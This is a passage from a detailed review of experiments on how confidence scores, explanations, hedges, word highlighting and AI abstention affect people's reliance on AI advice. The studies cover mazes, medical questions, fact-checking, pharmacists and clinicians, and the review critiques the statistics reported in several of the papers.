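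Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route. If the answer was wrong, the line went through a wall.

- **Difficulty of the task.** The line did not measurably reduce overreliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones, where finding the route alone took much more effort.
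- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than the line, and were no better than giving no explanation.
- **Obviousness of the mistake.** When the line turned blue after going through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

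These results suggest that some overreliance is a choice to save effort. Someone may understand that an answer could be wrong and still accept it because checking would take too long. Teaching this person what a confidence score means would do little to reduce their overreliance.

The calculation also suggests that scores and explanations could work together, with the score showing which answers are worth checking and a good explanation making them easier to check. With a reward of 50 cents, checking an answer that has a calibrated score of 95% is worth 2.5 cents, while checking one scored at 60% is worth 20 cents. Bansal's participants saw both scores and explanations but did no better, perhaps because highlighted words or a persuasive argument did not make the AI's mistakes easy enough to find.

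Explanations are rarely as easy to check as a route through a maze. A line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, while highlighting a word in a review gives very little proof. The blue line was also a perfect warning, because it appeared only when the answer was wrong. A real system that could detect its own mistakes so reliably could correct them instead. The evidence on written directions and blue lines is weaker because the researchers recruited those groups separately rather than randomly assigning people to each version.

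Kim's results suggest that the same principle applies to chatbots. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. Readers can notice the contradiction without looking anything up, much as people solving a maze can see a line go through a wall.

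However, the contradictions Kim and colleagues studied arose naturally in the answers to three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The explanations also came from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have fewer such clues.

Checking a source takes more effort, and people clicked on at least one link in only 22–28% of cases. Even so, the links reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points when there was no explanation. Some people probably found the mistake by reading the sources, since agreement with wrong answers should have risen if people had only taken the links as a sign of credibility. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and links to poor or invented ones could not help in this way.

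### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Some clinicians in Bussone's study wanted to know where the certainty percentage came from, which an explanation of the AI's answer does not cover. The explanations in Bansal's study gave reasons for the answer but not for the confidence score. *Why Not Both?* (2023), by Papantonis and Belle, also combined explanations with uncertainty estimates.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of an AI's uncertainty. They asked 208 people to imagine they were fact-checkers and gave them eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage, and could open two short evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

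One group also saw an explanation of which parts of the evidence had raised or lowered the AI's certainty. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and percentage. Sun's thesis reports the same experiment with further analyses.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
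| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used right verdicts or declined wrong ones | 70% | 68% | 69% |
| Confidence in their own decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Self-reported reliance on the AI (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Rating of the explanations' helpfulness (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The third row averages the results for right and wrong verdicts and is the experiment's closest approximation to a measure of accuracy. It is only an approximation because participants did not have to decide whether a claim was true, and researching a right verdict further might only have used up their time.

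The type of explanation made no measurable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, how confident they were, or how much they said they relied on the AI. But people who saw either kind of explanation rated it as more helpful than the repeated verdict, so higher ratings again came without better decisions.

The experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit. People whose explanation covered the uncertainty used wrong verdicts in 90 of 280 cases, while those without an explanation did so in 98 of 276. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 11 percentage points less overreliance to 5 points more.

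The certainty percentage itself was also useless for spotting mistakes, as in Bussone's study. Warren and colleagues chose two claims for each combination of right or wrong verdict and high or low certainty, so the AI was right half the time at either level. Participants still used the verdict more often when certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%). The experiment does not show what would happen if a company explained an informative score.

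The percentage was also easy to misread. The AI judged one claim, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, to be "false" with 31% certainty. The instructions described certainty as confidence that the verdict was correct. If the claim must be either true or false, a person who took 31% literally would conclude that the claim was probably true.

The system calculated the 31% from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over three options: true, false and not enough information. The most likely of three options must have a probability of at least 33%, so 31% cannot have been the probability of the model's most likely verdict. Someone asking how the system reached this number would need to know about this calculation, but the explanation discussed only the evidence.

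The explanation for the windmill claim listed one evidence document's denial of the claim as a reason for more certainty, and words from the same sentence as a reason for less, because they resembled the claim. This may describe the model's behaviour faithfully, but it shows a weakness in how the model handles text, not a real conflict in the evidence. One participant described some of the AI's output as "very contradictory and confused".

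The evidence documents seem to have mattered more than the certainty percentage. Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the percentage for 31%. Explaining the uncertainty did not lead people to use the percentage more. Participants who got an explanation cited the percentage in 27% of decisions, compared with 35% in the group without one.

About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than the share who clicked on links in Kim's study. Here the evidence was short and opened on the same screen. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some people apparently read the explanations instead of the evidence, although this did not measurably harm their decisions.

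Sun adds that people used the AI's verdict in 50% of cases where they said they had relied on the evidence and in 64% of cases where they had not. This might mean that reading the evidence made people more sceptical, or that people turned to the evidence when they already had doubts.

Sun also reports an overall correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how much they used its verdicts. But the thesis gives negative correlations within all three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35. The group averages are too similar for all these figures to be right, so they do not show whether self-reported reliance predicts behaviour.

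### Ratings of uncertainty displays

When people call an uncertainty display useful, they may mean that it helped them find a mistake, saved them time or reassured them that the answer was right. Warren's participants rated explanations as more useful when the AI was right (5.30 out of 7) than when it was wrong (4.56). The group that saw only the verdict repeated, with no reasons, gave similar ratings (5.16 and 4.24), so people were probably rating the AI's answer as much as the explanation.

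Users could therefore give higher ratings to a display that mostly shows high scores, just as people preferred sports forecasts with high probabilities. They could also give lower ratings to a display that prevents mistakes by making them work harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a later experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on enforced pauses, in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

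Asking people to give something up for a display may show how much they want it better than asking them to rate it. In the last maze study, 38 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation, either a line or written directions, for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits for the line than for the directions, and the line had also reduced overreliance more. But they had practised with both, and the line made the task easier as well as safer, so they may have given up the credits mainly to save effort.

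Ratings can still help designers find out whether people are willing to look at a display. But a test of whether the display protects people from the AI's mistakes has to include enough of those mistakes. In Buçinca's meal experiment, people were almost equally accurate with either explanation when the AI was right, so a test without AI mistakes would have given designers no reason to reject the explanation people preferred, even though it protected them less.

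## Experiments with language models that hedge, highlight or decline to answer

A skin-cancer app that chooses between two labels can give one confidence score for its whole answer, but a chatbot may write several paragraphs containing a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. Its designers can have it hedge, highlight doubtful words, score each step of its reasoning or decline to answer. These signals can vary between answers, unlike a fixed disclaimer that chatbots make mistakes.

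A hedge can make people more cautious about a chatbot in general, or it can help them spot wrong answers. General caution reduces overreliance but also leads people to reject good advice. This happened when Li and colleagues warned participants about an overconfident AI. To spot wrong answers, people need hedges that appear mostly on those answers or a practical way to check the answers themselves.

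### Where a chatbot's doubt comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate how unsure a language model is: reading the probability the model gave each word, asking the model how sure it is, and asking it the same question several times to see whether the answers agree.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are easy to collect, but they measure how likely the model was to write a word, not how likely the word is to be right. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a variable in a computer program. Many names would be correct, so each has a low probability. A model can also give a high probability to a false statement because it sounds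 like what people usually write.

Villavicencio and colleagues converted these probabilities into an uncertainty percentage for each word. If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 40%, their method takes the geometric mean, 69%, and displays an uncertainty of 31%. A reader could easily mistake this for a 31% chance that the word is wrong.

Asking a model for its confidence can produce more realistic numbers than its token probabilities do. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53% of the time. Its token probabilities for the piece it chose averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, it gave its chosen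 piece an average of 55%.

The more realistic number was hardly any better at revealing mistakes. With either method, a randomly chosen right pick scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the model's reported uncertainty. The model often settled on one look-alike, with nearly as much confidence as it had in the right piece, instead of spreading its confidence across the look-alikes.

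Repeated questioning estimates a model's confidence by counting contradictions. If the model answers a question ten more times and three of the new answers contradict the original, its confidence in the original is 70%. This takes more computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still look certain.

Even a good internal estimate helps users only if the model's wording reflects it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, measuring confidence from repeated answers. They calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences where a given hedge appeared, to test whether the model used hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if it didn't use them as people do.

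Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. Across different sets, the error was 12 to 29 points. Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A user can therefore learn more from whether a chatbot hedges than from which hedge it uses. The results also complicate Duan and colleagues' proposal to convert a model's hedges into numbers, because the conversion would probably have to differ between subjects.

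Models may also fail to express uncertainty. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%, although all three picked the wrong piece far more often than they asked.

### Hedges that appear at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested the effect of hedges that give no information about which answers are wrong. In total, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Everyone could use the internet. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, while a fourth had no AI. The researchers adapted the replies from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. One group saw no hedges. In another, half of the replies, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal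 hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Right final answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
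| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reliably lowered agreement and raised accuracy. With impersonal hedges, agreement also fell and accuracy also rose, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly cite this experiment as showing that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the hedges were as common on right answers as on wrong ones. People got better at rejecting wrong answers and no worse at accepting right ones. If they had rejected more answers at random, they would have lost as many right answers as they gained, so something else must have helped them tell the two apart.

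The most likely explanation is that the hedges prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. They also seem to have been more cautious about answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because the groups did not differ measurably in how often they searched overall, and the separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory.

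The effect of the impersonal hedges looks more like general caution. Within that group, a hedge raised users' accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw the first-person wording cited limits of the AI itself, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal wording. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Similarly, Gaertig and Simmons had found that people rated human advisers lower for being unsure themselves, but not for describing an event as uncertain. The first-person wording improved decisions the most, but it also made people least willing to use the system.

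The group with no AI did best, but this result depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, and people had responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, they would have been right in 77% of cases without the AI, 83% with unhedged answers and 86% with first-person hedges.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A chatbot could instead hedge only when its internal confidence is low. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps people judge its answers more accurately. Their experiments involved 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

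With the models' ordinary explanations, people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time. The models' own probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

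People also overestimated how often the models were right, at least on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence. The two models that answered multiple-choice questions got only 50% and 55% of them right, and participants who assumed the questions were typical had reason to expect higher accuracy.

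In further experiments, the researchers varied how sure the model said it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether its explanation was long, short or missing. People's estimates closely followed the wording. People also trusted the long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, more than the short ones, which had 24 to 34. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

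Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This simulated a chatbot whose wording always matches its confidence, but nobody used one. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges more, or might tire of them.

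Matching the wording improved people's estimates but not their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if people can't find a better one. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, as in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, leaves only the right one, but with four options it leaves three to choose from.

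The wording had a much weaker effect in an experiment by Warren and colleagues, who showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a chat about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots expressed the AI's confidence as a label, a percentage or a phrase in the reply. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of replies at an average of 3.77 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The average across all low-confidence displays was above the middle of the scale, even though the percentage version gave the AI's confidence as 30%.

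Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could compare many hedged and unhedged answers, whereas those in the study by Warren and colleagues saw just one. Someone who asks a chatbot an occasional question may therefore pay less attention to a hedge than experiments with dozens of questions suggest. But Warren and colleagues measured only what people thought of the replies, not whether they would have acted on them.

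### Hedges that point to the mistakes

In their puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues compared hedges that marked mistakes accurately with hedges that did not. They showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person told an AI which piece to place. Participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept the AI's move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

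One group of participants read the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. A second group also read a precise description of the piece the AI had picked. Two more groups got the description with a hedge on some moves. For one, the researchers used the right answers to place the hedges, which covered about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged the moves for which the model reported high uncertainty. A fifth group read the original message but could see the board.

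| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 | 86 |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 | 86 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 | 59 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 | 57 |
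| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 | 83 |

People who read only the original message accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A plain description helped a good deal, even though it expressed no doubt, because participants could compare "a blue spiral" with the instruction. People who saw accurate hedges did better still, about as well as those who could see the board.

The hedges based on the model's uncertainty made the AI sound just as unsure, but they did not improve decisions. They marked 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, marking moves at random would have done almost as well. People accepted the right moves that carried a hedge less often (49%, compared with 87% when they saw only the description). They accepted the wrong moves that had no hedge slightly more often (62%, compared with 56%), perhaps because they took a missing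 hedge as a sign of confidence.

Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a poorly aimed hedge can do more harm than good. Their data suggest this but do not establish it, because the group that saw poorly aimed hedges did not differ reliably from the group that saw the description alone. It did reliably worse than the group that saw accurate hedges.

Hedges placed almost at random did not help in this experiment, although random first-person hedges had helped in the medical one. One likely reason is that the medical participants could look up the answer, so even a badly placed hedge could prompt them to check and find the AI's mistake. The puzzle participants had only a recorded conversation to go on. They could say that they would ask the AI to explain, but they never saw a reply.

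Like the blue line in the maze experiment, the accurate hedges depended on knowing in advance which answers were wrong. They therefore show how much a good signal could help, not what a company can build today. The AI was also wrong unusually often in this task, so people had more to gain from doubting it.

### Highlighting the doubtful words

Highlighting can be more specific than a hedge, because it shows which part of a long answer may be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested highlighting with 30 programmers, who completed short Python tasks starting from flawed code written by a language model. The code had either no highlights, highlights on the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, or highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most likely to change.

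Highlighting the code that was likely to need changing helped programmers finish faster and focus their edits on the marked code. Highlighting the low-probability tokens was no better than no highlighting. In one piece of code, the first kind of highlighting marked a "1" that should have been "-1", while the second marked a function name that was not necessarily wrong.

To predict the changes, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same code and counted how many of them changed each token. The successful highlights were therefore close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a company could make similar predictions for new code by learning from its records of past edits, but their experiment did not test this. The experiment provides stronger evidence that token probabilities are a poor guide to where mistakes are.

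When asked about other designs, the programmers strongly preferred shading over exact probabilities, which they thought could be distracting. They also wanted to know why a piece of code was doubtful.

Villavicencio and colleagues compared highlighting with broader displays in an experiment with 192 people. All had used language models before, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them wrong. Participants could also open links to sources or search Google next to each reply.

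The content of the replies was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- no uncertainty information
- one score for the whole reply, which the model had given itself, shown as a red bar
- a diagram of the model's main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its own score, again based on the model's self-report
- the text of the reply with each word shaded according to its token probability, in a darker red for less likely words.

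| | No uncertainty | Whole reply | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Right final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Said they had relied on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Clicked on a link | 55.7% | no reliable change | 31.8% | no reliable change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no reliable change | 24.7% | no reliable change |
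| Confidence in their own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people measurably more accurate. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI by 5.6 percentage points. Agreement rose both when the AI was right, from about 82% to 88%, and when it was wrong, by 6 or 11 points depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates one uses.

This was the most detailed display, yet the only one that increased agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the rest of the text. If only a few words are red, readers may assume the others have been checked. But a false statement in common phrasing may have no shading. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

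The scores for the whole reply and for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. Lower confidence could be useful if it led people to ask a doctor, but participants couldn't do that in this experiment or in the skin-image one.

The study cannot show that the level of detail caused the differences, because the four designs also used different estimates of uncertainty and different formats, such as a diagram and shaded text. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated to test the kind of information that current systems could provide. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined," and another remarked that the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answers. Better scores might have produced a different result.

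### Displays that replace checking

People who saw the step-by-step diagram checked less than the group without uncertainty information. They clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7%, and also searched the web less. One explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information." Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated studying the diagram as a form of checking, and so saw less need to consult other sources.

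This would make uncertainty information a substitute for verification instead of a prompt for it. Verification differs from a confidence score because a model that gets a fact wrong can also give a misleading score, and checking a source can reveal both errors.

The arguments in the diagram may have mattered more than the scores. The other groups read the reply as ordinary text, but the diagram laid out the reasons for and against the main claim, as an explanation would. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, people who received explanations opened fewer evidence documents. Researchers would need to show the same diagram without scores to separate the two effects.

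Some of the checks people skipped may not have mattered. When the AI was wrong, people with the diagram searched the web about as often as people without uncertainty information (32% compared with 33%). When it was right, they searched less (15% compared with 27%). The diagram may have helped some people save their searches for the weaker answers, although this difference could also be chance. People with the diagram also clicked links less, whether the AI was right or wrong. Agreement with wrong answers and accuracy hardly changed, so the study found no measurable harm from the reduced checking.

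Checking did not guarantee a right answer. One participant reported carefully verifying the answers by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The questions were hard enough that a lay person could find the relevant pages and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the later study by Kim and colleagues, links to sources did reduce agreement with wrong answers, but those questions were about general knowledge.

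Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, about what a chatbot's confidence meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings within one interview. One person's response suggests how a score could discourage checking. They thought that a very confident chatbot must already have double-checked its answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

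This misunderstanding could lead directly to overreliance, because a user who takes 85% as proof that the answer has been checked has no reason to look further. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this interpretation is, and nobody observed whether it led the interviewees to accept wrong answers.

Other interviewees used confidence as designers intend. One said that it would help in deciding "how much research I should put in myself". The same researchers surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways respondents said they currently check answers. They more often searched online or read the sources the chatbot provided.

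AI answers can lead people to check less even when they come without a confidence score. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants without AI reported using their own internet search for 93% of their answers. Participants who saw unhedged AI answers reported doing so for 19%. Many of them said they had used the linked sources instead, but they clicked on a link for only about a third of the questions. One participant accepted an answer if the title of a link seemed to agree with it. Hedging could therefore restore only part of the checking that the AI's answers had replaced.

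### Declining to answer

When a model declines to answer, users don't have to interpret its uncertainty, because there is no answer to follow. In cases like the low-score ones in the worked example, this helps only if the user does better alone than the AI would have done.

Refusals may also change how people treat the answers a system does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Participants chose an option before and after seeing the AI's advice, and got no feedback on whether they were right. For about half of them, the AI advised on every decision. For the rest, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. This second group had read in the instructions that the AI would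 give advice when its input was likely to help.

The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice. Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest, 53% switched if the AI had sometimes declined to give advice earlier, compared with 38% if it had always given it. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of refusals differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016).

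Among the self-rated experts, the difference came more from a fall in acceptance with the constant adviser than from a rise with the one that sometimes declined to answer. When their first choice was poor, those with the constant adviser accepted its advice 57% of the time before the two conditions diverged and 41% afterwards. With the adviser that sometimes declined, acceptance went from 61% to 67%.

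Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, arguing that weighing up advice is tiring for people who already have a firm opinion. The self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes declined to answer. However, in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people who had accepted more advice might have remembered the task as easier.

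The constant adviser may also have irritated users by disagreeing with them needlessly. Each problem had two good options, and on two of the first six decisions this adviser recommended one of them even to people who had already chosen the other. The adviser that declined gave no recommendation then, so its users faced less of this disagreement. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they had few self-rated experts to examine.

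The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could not make participants' choices worse. The self-rated experts were underrelying on it, and those who saw refusals made better final choices. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the same willingness to accept its advice could have led to more overreliance.

In the experiment, the AI declined to answer at random, and participants had no way to find this out. The instructions gave them a reason to trust the remaining advice, since an AI that answers only when it can help should be right more often when it does. That inference would have been sensible if the AI had withheld its weaker answers.

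## Studies of professionals and of products in use

Most participants in the experiments described so far had no training in the task and little to lose from a wrong answer. Professionals might use uncertainty information better because they know more about the cases, and they might be more careful because their mistakes can harm people. But their experience could also lead them to ignore the system when it is right.

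### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. In a simulated routine safety check, they compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference photograph of the right medicine, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without, and 24 of each hundred contained the wrong medicine.

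Half of the pharmacists saw a plain version of the AI's advice, which showed whether the pills matched the reference in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half saw the same information with a histogram summarising the probabilities from the model's 50 estimates for each photograph.

The table shows the share of bottles that pharmacists correctly accepted or rejected. They saw a different set of photographs when working without AI, so each figure in the no-AI column covers either all correctly filled bottles or all misfilled ones.

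| | Bottles per pharmacist | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly filled, AI advised accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correctly filled, AI advised rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Misfilled, AI advised rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, AI advised accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

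Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to accept the wrong medicine. But each pharmacist received such advice for only two bottles, so the 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions is too small to support the conclusion.

The evidence is better for the bottles that the AI advised rejecting. Pharmacists with the histogram caught more real misfills (317 of 330, compared with 303) and overruled more false alarms (207 of 240, compared with 195). The histogram seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad, which few of the displays tested on lay people did.

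When the AI advised accepting a bottle, however, the histogram mostly made pharmacists more suspicious. Pharmacists who saw it rejected 53 of the 900 correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved, while those who saw the plain version rejected 7 of 900. These extra rejections made the histogram group slightly less accurate overall.

Accepting the wrong medicine is much worse than checking a bottle twice, so accuracy is not the best way to choose between the two versions. Across 1,500 checks in each group, pharmacists with the histogram caught 16 more misfills and made 34 more needless rejections. Lester and colleagues consider the added safety worth the extra checks.

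Misfills are much rarer in a real pharmacy than in the trial, though. The paper cites an error rate of 1.5% and an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week in a community pharmacy. If pharmacists there reacted to correct advice as they did in the trial, the histogram would cause about 60 more needless rejections a week and catch about three more misfills a month. That is roughly 80 needless rejections for each extra misfill caught, compared with two in the trial. The histogram might still be worthwhile if a second look takes only a few seconds.

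Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster than those with the plain version, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds on average, depending on the kind of bottle. So slowing down, which some researchers credit for the benefits of uncertainty information, cannot explain why they caught more misfills. The speed difference may be due to who was in each group, since each had only 15 people. The histogram group was younger (36 on average, compared with 43) and included five hospital pharmacists, compared with one in the other group.

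### Specialists who keep their own answer

In the study by Küper and colleagues, the dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Lay people behaved very differently in Cao and colleagues' skin-image experiment, which also used an AI that was right about 80% of the time.

| | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people (Cao and colleagues) | 53% | 47% |
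| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 10% | 86% |

The specialists abandoned far fewer correct answers than the lay people did, and they also ignored far more good advice. The two studies used different images and scoring rules, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Among the dermatologists, those with more years of experience relied on the AI less.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates how stubborn the dermatologists were. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and an answer counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A doctor who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the advice seriously, but Küper and colleagues would have counted this as a failure to adopt it. Answers near the middle counted as wrong even if the doctor was undecided.

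The dermatologists saw a form of uncertainty information, because the AI's advice appeared as a percentage, such as 83% malignant. But the researchers set each percentage at a random distance, between 15 and 25 points, from the end of the scale, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. Everyone saw these percentages, so the study cannot show whether they affected reliance. It also cannot show whether an informative score would have persuaded the specialists to accept more of the correct advice.

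### Clinicians with confidence scores

The 2026 review *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* warns that clinicians may ignore overly complex uncertainty information and treat the AI's output as simply right or wrong. The pharmacists did not ignore the uncertainty information they were given, and neither did the clinicians in the breast cancer experiment reported in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025).

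In that experiment, 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's suggested diagnosis, and in later stages also saw its probability for each of the three options. When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probabilities. When it was higher, showing the probabilities made no measurable difference to trust, agreement or time taken.

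The abstract draws a stronger conclusion, that high confidence "substantially increased trust" and led to overreliance. But the increase in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and the evidence for overreliance is doubtful because the results table probably contains an error. In the table, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when confidence was high (p = 0.02) and by 8.7 points when confidence was low (p = 0.675). Both results can be correct only if the second estimate is about 30 times less precise than the first, but for every other outcome in the table, the two estimates are about equally precise.

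Two of the entries are probably swapped. If the p-values are swapped, the reliable fall in accuracy came with low confidence, and high confidence made little difference. If the percentages are swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points with high confidence.

Neither version would show that the scores caused the fall. The AI was presumably less confident about harder images, which clinicians would get wrong more often anyway. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results.

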